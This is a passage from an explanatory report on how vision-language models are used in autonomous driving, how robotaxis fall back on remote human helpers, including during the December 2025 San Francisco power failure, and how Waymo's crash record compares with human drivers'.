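Waymo describes a design in which a VLM advises a faster system that does the driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of designs "dual-system".

The VLM interprets camera images, recognizing for instance that a police officer is sending traffic into the left-hand lane. It passes its conclusion to the planner, either in words or as a set of numbers. The planner uses this along with the positions and speeds of everything nearby, and keeps recalculating the path while the VLM produces its next output. Waymo trained its VLM with Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, so that it could use Gemini's world knowledge in unusual scenes.

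If the VLM is late or wrong, the fast system still brakes for a person in the road. Hu and colleagues add that the planner can enforce physical limits and safety constraints whatever advice it receives. But the planner also has to give the advice enough weight. A hint that the road is closed will change nothing if the planner's penalty for stopping in a fast lane exceeds its penalty for ignoring the hint, and engineers or training data have to set that balance. Some advice, such as how to respond to an officer's signal, can also be out of date within five seconds, while advice about a flooded street stays valid for longer.

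### Reasoning in words, then a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that handles the whole driving task, outputting driving actions or a path as well as words. A prominent example is NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), built on a VLM that NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it about the physical world.

The model takes in images from several cameras and the car's own recent motion. It first writes a short piece of reasoning meant to link something visible to a decision, such as slowing because a cone has closed the lane. A separate component then turns the model's output into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, by choosing the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns at each point. This component uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, because writing out a path as text is slow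 and ignores how a car can move.

NVIDIA criticized the reasoning examples that earlier developers had used for training. Many contained only a general call for caution, or reasons such as sunny weather or a wide road. Some referred to events later in the clip, which a driver could not have known about. NVIDIA therefore wrote new examples, partly by hand and partly with software, that tie each decision to a cause visible at the time. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the reasoning and its agreement with the path.

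*SteerVLA* combines the two designs. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a VLM can lose its general abilities when developers retrain it to output steering and speed, which are unlike anything in its earlier training. They therefore use two models. One takes the front camera's image, reasons about the scene and writes a detailed instruction, for example to speed up and turn left widely while watching the junction. The other receives the instruction without the reasoning and outputs the path.

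Gao and colleagues needed recordings of driving with matching instructions to train the models, but very few exist. They had a small Gemini model write the instructions from the car's recorded speed and heading. It turned "the car is continuing straight" into a sentence saying that the car speeds up, holds its speed and drifts slightly to the right.

### Scoring a path through an unusual scene

*WOD-E2E*, Waymo's public collection of difficult scenes, has become a standard test for these models. Its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, are sorted into 11 groups, including construction zones, cyclists, special vehicles and debris such as animals or furniture. Waymo had Gemini 2.5 Pro use front-camera footage to rate the rarity of scenes in this and other collections from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and its scores were higher than the other collections' throughout.

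Most tests of driving models measure how far the proposed path is from the one the human driver took. This can be misleading in an unusual scene, where stopping and steering around an obstacle may be equally right, and a driver may be right to go partly off the road to avoid a crash. Waymo instead had expert raters score three five-second paths for a chosen moment in a clip, from 0 for the worst driving to 10 for the best. At least one path had to score above 6. A model's score depends on how closely its path matches the paths the raters rated highly.

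This is an open-loop test, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded moment but no car follows it. The test cannot show whether the car would recover from a small mistake or how other drivers would react.

Poutine, a VLA that reasons in words, won Waymo's 2025 contest on this collection, and *Alpamayo-R1* cites the result as evidence that reasoning helps. But Waymo reports that the leading entries also included diffusion planners and conventional networks. So a model could do well on these scenes without broad world knowledge, perhaps because many of them, such as a car cutting in, require good driving more than unusual knowledge.

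### SteerVLA's gains in simulation

Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA in closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence or collision, so a car that finishes the route with one 0.6 penalty scores 60.

SteerVLA scored 90.71, 4.77 points above SimLingo, the best earlier model in the comparison. In 11 kinds of scene that Gao and colleagues picked out as long-tail, the average gain was 8.04 points.

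| Scene | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| Traffic accident in the lane | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Illegally parked vehicle | 10 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Car door opens into traffic | 5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Cyclist at the roadside | 10 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
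| Loss of tyre grip | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard braking for an obstacle | 5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100 | 95.0 |

Construction zones, accidents and blocked junctions account for about 98% of the net gain, although they make up only 25 of the 80 routes. In all of them something blocks the way ahead, and the car must decide whether to wait or go round. Most of the other differences are too small to be conclusive, because each scene has only five routes and a single route falling from 100 to 50 would lower the scene's average by 10 points.

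The comparison also doesn't isolate world knowledge, because SimLingo and SteerVLA start from the same small VLM and learn from the same recordings of simulated driving. Splitting the work between two models added 2.87 of the 4.77 points, and more detailed training text added the other 1.90. The experiment therefore supports a particular way of using a VLM. Measuring what the VLM's general training contributes would require comparing SteerVLA with an identical model trained only on driving.

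In NVIDIA's main comparison, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a baseline that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These results suggest that learning to reason in words improves driving, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from knowledge acquired outside driving. NVIDIA also reports a 45% improvement in reasoning quality, but another AI model graded it, so the improvements in the planned path are better evidence.

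### Naming an object is not noticing that it matters

In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could find the objects in a road scene that should influence the driver, point to them in the image and explain what they meant for the car. People with driving experience had marked up to five such objects in each frame from *WOD-E2E* and ranked them by importance, producing 416,119 labelled frames.

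Before training on these labels, the general models were much better at naming objects than at picking out the ones that mattered. Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, found only 43% of the important objects, but gave the right type for 89% of those it found. Qwen3-VL found 10%. All the models had already trained on the driving recordings in Waymo's collection, so they had not learned what to look for from recordings without such labels.

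After training, six of the eight models found 74% to 79% of the important objects, and the other two found 62% and 67%. Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format, since a model also had to point close to the object to get credit. Even so, the models needed hundreds of thousands of labelled driving frames, which weakens the claim that a model with world knowledge can manage without driving examples.

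The trained models remained poor at judging what road users were about to do. Seven of them identified the right intention for fewer than half of the objects, and the best, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, did so for 58%. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models seeing one frame at a time, which makes movement hard to judge. They also trained three of the models on the same reasoning text without the objects' locations. Including the locations raised Alpamayo 1.5 from 7.10 to 7.81 on Waymo's 10-point rater score, but Qwen3-VL only from 7.44 to 7.54. Most of Qwen3-VL's improvement from 5.37 to 7.54 came from other parts of the training.

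Pointing also helps guard against invented objects. Bao and colleagues warn that models that reason in text alone may describe what such scenes usually contain rather than what is in the image. After writing "construction zone ahead", for example, a model is likely to add "worker in the road" whether or not anyone is there. If the model has to mark the worker's position, software can check that position against the lidar data. Bao and colleagues' main scores count only the important objects a model found, so they do not measure how often models invent objects.

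If a model reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car stops needlessly, which is what Uber's engineers feared from false alarms. A model that makes up an explanation for what it sees may be more dangerous. For example, if it wrongly decides that a stationary fire engine is "parked", it could lead the planner to drive past it.

### When the words and the path disagree

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' driving matches their written reasoning. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes from city streets and highways in south-west Germany. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, night driving, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

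A program read each model's reasoning and sorted the stated steering and speed changes into categories, separately for the first three seconds and the next two. It sorted the model's actual path in the same way. The researchers also scored the path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. An expert-like path scored 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed 7, a reasonable path that did not follow the instruction 4, and a crash 0.

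They then made a simple formula for the car's motion carry out the stated actions, and scored the resulting path too.

| Model | Scenes where it carried out every stated action | Score of its own path | Score of the path built from its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
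| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

The percentages in the second column are low partly because a scene counts as a match only if all four stated actions match. A model that matched each action 77% of the time, independently, would match all four in only 35% of scenes (0.77⁴). The average match per action ranged from 50% to 77%, so the models still contradicted their own stated actions at least 23% of the time.

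When a model's words and path disagreed, a path built from the words was usually better. Excluding ties, this was true of most disagreements for eight of the ten models, with AutoVLA highest at 86%. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models contain "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", meaning that they choose sensible actions but turn them into poor paths.

That conclusion probably gives the models' reasoning too much credit. The researchers tuned the motion formula on expert driving from the same dataset but did not tune the models' own paths this way, so some of the gain comes from the tuning. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gain was 0.05 points, smaller than the variation between runs. Describing actions in words also loses detail. Even when the formula used the expert driver's own actions, sorted into the same categories, the path scored only 5.93.

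The two Alpamayo models, which drove best, are the exception. Their paths were better than their stated plans. When the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of each model that produces the path, the scores rose by only 0.12 and 0.04. They then raised a setting that makes word choice more random until the reasoning was nonsense, but the paths changed only moderately.

This result and NVIDIA's finding that reasoning improves planning can both be true, though they seem to conflict. NVIDIA compared its reasoning model with a baseline that outputs only a path, while Wagner and colleagues removed the written reasoning from later models that had already learned to use it. Training a model to explain its decisions may teach it which parts of a scene matter, even if its explanations don't affect the paths it later plans.

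One attraction of these designs is that engineers could read the reasoning to find out why the car did something, but this only works if the system used that reasoning to calculate the car's path. After the Tempe crash, investigators could follow the software's labels and forecasts because the planner had acted on them. A sentence about yielding to a cyclist would mislead an investigator if the system had calculated the path without it.

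The study also contains some of the best evidence that general knowledge helps with rare scenes. The Gemini and GPT models had no special training for driving and received only one front-camera image, yet they outscored two conventional driving networks, UniAD (3.29) and DMAD (3.52), which received all the camera images. Neither group had trained on these German scenes. Gemini 3.6 Flash is one of Google's faster, lighter models, so a stronger one might do better.

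But a score of about 4 corresponds to a safe path that ignores the instruction. The test was also open-loop. When the researchers compared the scores with results from closed-loop simulation, the correlation was 0.59, so the scores account for only about a third of the variation in simulated driving (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

### What delay costs on the road

The models in Bao and colleagues' study took between 4.5 and 7 seconds per frame once they had learned to write out their reasoning. At 25 mph, a car covers 50 to 78 metres in that time. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds on a single data-centre processor, in which time the car would travel 28 metres. The delay did not matter in its test because a simulator can pause while the model works. Gao and colleagues say they did not try to speed up the model.

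Whether such a delay matters depends on how early the hazard is visible. In Tempe, the car had about 3.5 seconds between first detecting the woman and the last moment to begin a full stop, too little time for any of the eight models in the study to answer. A flood could in principle allow more time. But a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 80 metres while waiting 4.5 seconds for an answer, and needs another 53 metres to stop gently, so the software would have to recognise the water, despite reflections, from more than 130 metres away.

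Alpamayo-R1 is much faster. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from camera to path in tests on a real car. A car at 25 mph travels about a metre in that time. When Bao and colleagues trained an Alpamayo-R1 model to give longer explanations, it wrote about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) in 7 seconds, or about 17 milliseconds per token. At that rate, it could write only about six tokens in 99 milliseconds, and writing out a path of 64 points with three numbers each would take more than three seconds, even with one token per number. The 99-millisecond result must therefore depend on writing very little or on much faster computation.

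The car's limited computing power also restricts how much a model can know. NVIDIA found that Alpamayo-R1 improved steadily as it grew from half a billion to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but larger models need more computation for every word. Wagner and colleagues ran the GPT, Claude and Gemini Flash models through their makers' online services. A car that relied on a remote model would need a connection even when a storm or a crowd might have overloaded the network.

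To save time, a driving system can reason before acting in some scenes and act directly in others, as AutoVLA does. But some fast part of the system must first notice that a scene is unusual. If it mistakes a flooded road for wet asphalt, the system will act without reasoning first.

### Floods, fire engines and hand signals

Few studies directly test models on the scenes that have troubled robotaxis. For example, Waymo's 11 groups, Gao and colleagues' 11 scenes and the German dataset have no category for floods. In the closest test, a VLM estimated water depth from photographs of flooded New York streets but did not have to steer. Its estimates were much better when researchers supplied the heights of common objects, so it either lacked those facts or did not use them unprompted.

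On SteerVLA's five simulated routes with emergency vehicles, the score rose from 70 to 76. Gao and colleagues attribute some failures to the single front camera, which cannot see an ambulance coming from behind, a problem that more world knowledge would not solve.

None of these studies reports a separate score for hand signals. The existing results are not encouraging, because gestures involve movement and models that judge intentions from single frames are wrong about half the time. Even perfect gesture recognition would not have prevented the May 2026 crash, because Waymo's car interpreted the officer's signal correctly but then failed to retain it.

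The experiments test different links between knowledge and driving, in very different settings.

| Experiment | What it tests | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| New York flood photographs | Knowing the heights of objects and applying them when asked | Still photographs |
| Bao and colleagues | Noticing what matters, and proposing a path | Recorded drives |
| Wagner and colleagues | Whether the path follows the stated plan | Recorded drives |
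| Gao and colleagues | The path, from image to outcome | Mainly simulation |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, planning gains | The path, with and without reasoning | Recorded drives and simulation |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, tests on a car | Delay and ordinary city driving | City streets |

Only the results in the last row come from a car on the road. NVIDIA says those tests confirmed the model's speed and its successful use in a city. The gains NVIDIA highlights on difficult scenes come from recordings and simulation.

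Waymo's robotaxis are the more important road test. In 2025 the company described a VLM as part of its driving system. The flood in San Antonio and the officer's missed signal came in 2026. Waymo has not disclosed whether the VLM was running in those cars, what hint it gave, or whether the planner used it. The company could measure the VLM's contribution by replaying recorded drives without the hints and counting how often the path changes and how often it gets worse. It has not published such a count.

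## What happens when the car cannot work out a scene?

A driverless car will sometimes meet a scene that its software cannot interpret, whatever data and models its makers have used. It can ask a person for help or stop. Its operator can also keep it away from places and weather where such scenes are likely. All three fallbacks work best when few cars need them at once, but on the evening of 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco made many of Waymo's cars ask for help.

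### Asking a person

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies the same questions about remote assistance. Their replies, including those from Aurora (2026) and Zoox, are the fullest public description of how it works.

The car contacts the helper first. In its letter to Markey, Waymo explains that when its software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question to a free helper who has passed a test on that type of question. Helpers do not watch particular cars. Waymo's questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get round an obstacle. At Motional, the helper sees the view from the car's outside cameras and the software's proposed plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

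The software then decides what to do with the answer. The companies say it will refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way. According to Waymo, the software keeps working while it waits and settles the vast majority of its questions before a helper answers.

Waymo says the car gets an answer to its question in "a matter of seconds" on average, but does not give a number. Sending the data one way typically takes 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. The rest is the time a person needs to look at the scene and respond. Waymo does not intend these exchanges to prevent collisions, which the car has to avoid by itself.

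The delays in the table come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry.

| Company | Where the helpers are | One-way delay | Can a helper drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 or 250 ms | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
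| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

In February 2026, Waymo had 70 helpers for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the helpers were in the Philippines. A specialised American team deals with collisions and the police.

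All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen. Without these figures, outsiders cannot work out how close a company's helpers are to their limit. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

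The companies say their software will ignore bad advice, but it has much less information for judging advice when the car requests help because its sensors have left it unsure. A car can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts the companies' assurance because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a helper gave it a wrong answer.

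### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose that each of 1,000 cars asks one question every 100 minutes, and that a helper takes two minutes to answer. The fleet asks 10 questions a minute, so 20 helpers are busy on average (10 × 2). Questions arrive unevenly, so the company needs some spare staff. If the cars ask independently of one another, only about one question in 40 has to wait when there are 30 helpers, according to a standard formula for telephone call centres.

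Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare helpers. A fleet of 4,000 cars would keep 80 helpers busy on average, and 100 would be enough for the same service. The number of spare helpers falls from half the number of busy ones to a quarter, because the ups and downs of many unrelated questions largely cancel out.

If a citywide event makes each of the 1,000 cars request help every five minutes, the fleet sends 200 requests a minute. At two minutes each, these would keep 400 helpers busy, but the 30 on duty can answer only 15 a minute. After an answer, a car drives for about three minutes before it needs help again, so about 45 cars are moving at any moment. The other 955 stand still, and each waits about an hour for an answer.

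A real company would suspend service long before that, and some cars would resolve their own questions. But the spare helpers are meant to handle questions that arrive together by chance, and there are far too few of them when all the questions have the same cause. If the company hired 400 helpers, most of them would be idle on nearly every day of the year.

A flood could require even more helpers, because judging the depth of water takes longer than confirming that a traffic light is off. If each answer took five minutes instead of two, the same 200 questions a minute would require 1,000 helpers, one for every car.

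### The power failure of December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It also sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

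Waymo (2026) described what happened in an answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions until a helper replied. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to its depots.

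Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they may have needed outside help, though some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to collect the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of these cases at 63 or more.

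Questions from the cars arrived in a spike, the helpers had other cities to serve, and only those certified for this type of question could answer it. The average demand doesn't look overwhelming. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 20 a minute even if they crossed them all before rides stopped. At that rate, 70 helpers who each took a minute per answer could have confirmed every crossing. The surge began at about sunset. Unlit streets may have made the cars less certain, although Waymo does not say so, and the evening's traffic is another possible cause.

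*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most occurred between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

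A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who called the company's emergency line was on hold at 5:45 and still on hold at 5:53.

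Dispatchers called that line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power failure had therefore overloaded a second queue, which was meant to clear up problems caused by the first. California has since required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

These records probably miss many incidents, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The city also acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure. Waymo and the city disagree on some points. Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city found at least four such incidents.

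### One cause, many failures

An event that affects many cars at once can increase requests for help and also disrupt the systems the cars depend on. During one power outage, Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own depots had lost power. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which a car needs to reach a remote helper. Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

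According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff handle each car separately. Even if a helper correctly tells a car to go, it will stay stuck if the car in front is still waiting for help.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars mostly did what Waymo had designed them to do, but that design included the rule that made them wait for an answer, and nobody had revised the rule as the fleet grew.

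Waymo has made two main changes. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have more context and send fewer questions. It has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dead traffic signals. These changes should help in the next power failure, though with fewer human checks at dark junctions. Neither would obviously help in an earthquake, when cars might send questions about rubble, smoke and crowds. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

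San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and exercises with city agencies to test those plans. It also wants to know where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the commission that the power failure raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address. That is hard to accept, given that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

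Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would need about 470 helpers on duty at February's ratio. It expects to need fewer helpers per car as its software improves. That would save money on ordinary days but leave a smaller reserve for a day like 20 December.

### When stopping is the hazard

A stop does little harm if it is short, rare and out of the way. If 1,000 cars each stopped once a day for two minutes, on average only one or two would be stopped this way at any moment. Designers can reasonably treat such a stop as the safe default. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman on stops at a larger scale: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

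Even a single stopped car is dangerous in a fast lane, in rising water or in front of an ambulance, but moving can be worse, as the Cruise pullover showed. A car that has stopped because it could not work out the scene is poorly equipped to decide whether to stay put or move.

Companies differ on whether a remote helper may drive a stuck car. Tesla allows it when the car is almost stationary and everything else has failed. This can avoid a wait for someone to arrive, but the helper has to drive using delayed video. Waymo rules out remote driving, except for a tool that can edge a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

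Without a remote driver, moving a stopped car out of the way can be slow. During the storm of November 2026, a car carrying a passenger stopped at a flooded junction in San Francisco. Staff tried and failed for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane, Infobae reported.

### Not driving there

The remaining fallback is to narrow the operational design domain before the car gets into difficulty. A company can restrict driving by weather, as Waymo did when it suspended rides in five southern cities in May 2026 because of flooding. It can also restrict driving by place, such as keeping cars off freeways or streets that flood, or by time, as Austin's school district wanted for the hours when school buses run.

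Pausing service is the most reliable of the three fallbacks, because a car in a depot cannot misread a flood or block a fire engine. Before the second San Francisco storm, Waymo also presented its pause as a way to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times. But passengers lose the service when walking or waiting for a bus is least pleasant, and some will drive instead.

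Forecasts are also imprecise. If one heavy-rain warning in five led to floods, a company that paused for every warning would suspend service on four passable days for each flooded one. If it waited until the streets flooded, it would have to drive its cars back through the water. Blackouts and earthquakes come without warning. In December, Waymo suspended rides nearly an hour after the requests surged and about six hours after the first traffic signals failed.

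Staying away also limits what the software can learn, because a fleet that never drives in floods records none. Companies can make up for part of this with test drives and simulation. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 but is still testing its cars in snow, so it has to decide each winter day whether to run them.

### A crutch or a division of labour?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that cars that often need human help are less autonomous than their makers claim. The companies reply that the software does all the driving and that people add context in a few odd cases. Aurora compares its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a whole flight, because its helpers answer one question and move on.

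Motional offers some evidence that reliance on people can shrink. About 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. The company credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance, and it also trains its system on paths that its remote helpers have approved. But Motional did not publish the total number of sessions, so the share could also have fallen because sessions about other problems increased sharply.

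The power failure partly supports both sides. Waymo's cars applied the rule for a dark signal thousands of times, so the episode is only weak evidence that they lacked commonsense about junctions. But an unsure human driver at a dark junction can watch the other drivers and edge forward, while a car that has to wait for permission depends on its helper in a way that a lorry driver does not depend on a dispatcher.

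Relying on people is sensible for odd situations that come up one at a time, because a person can interpret a strange road closure in seconds and one helper can serve dozens of cars. But relying on people is a poor substitute for commonsense when the car does not realise that it needs help, as in the Cruise crash and the police hand-signal crash of May 2026.

Markey had asked the seven companies how often a helper's answer changes what the car was going to do, but none of them gave a figure. That figure would help settle the argument, because helpers who rarely change the car's plan are mostly a second check, while helpers who often change it are supplying judgement that the software lacks.

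## Would human drivers have done better?

People also drive into floods, pass stopped school buses and hit pedestrians. A fair comparison would cover the same miles and the same kinds of scene, but only the per-mile figures are good. Nearly all of those figures concern Waymo, because the other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

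### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It uses police reports and traffic data to estimate how many crashes, regardless of fault, average drivers would have had over that distance on the same kinds of street. The first two rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
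|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

With only three serious crashes, the size of the reduction is uncertain. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. That puts the reduction somewhere between 85% and 99%, accounting only for chance.

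Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse.

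The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never would, so for *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of hundreds of incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

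The estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research that Waymo promotes, as Gizmodo pointed out, citing Bloomberg. Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers can download the raw data. One defender of the figures told The Argument that the analysis would be more credible from outsiders, but that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS study has since provided much of that outside analysis, although it still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo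 researchers.

Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on the method. Waymo puts the rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures by almost half to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and riskier. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method.

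Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, and consider both comparisons legitimate. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. To match Waymo's record, these drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver.

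Newer cars explain little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

Professional drivers might be a tougher standard. Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the claim wrong, and Waymo says that no public data allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's rate in any such comparison would be uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes.

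Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo car with nobody inside, which lowers the company's injury rate. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. Both Waymo and IIHS excluded freeways from their figures.

Deaths remain the largest gap in the evidence, because Waymo has too few miles to compare them separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, even 271 million miles would result in only about six fatal crashes.

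### What a crash count leaves out

The failures that made robotaxis notorious in 2026 hardly appear in these figures. The San Antonio car was empty when the creek swept it away. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school bus fault, and a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. The 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power failure would count only if someone had crashed into one of the cars. Waymo also excludes crashes that its car may have helped to cause without colliding with anything, because police data do the same for human drivers.

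Human drivers also cause near misses and obstructions that crash records don't count, such as when they double-park in front of fire stations or fail to make room for ambulances.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had. To outweigh that benefit, blocked ambulances and stalled cars would need to have killed or seriously injured dozens of people without anyone connecting the harm to Waymo. That is unlikely, but a smaller toll could easily go unnoticed, since a patient who dies after a delayed ambulance does not appear in a crash report.

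### The same scenes with people driving

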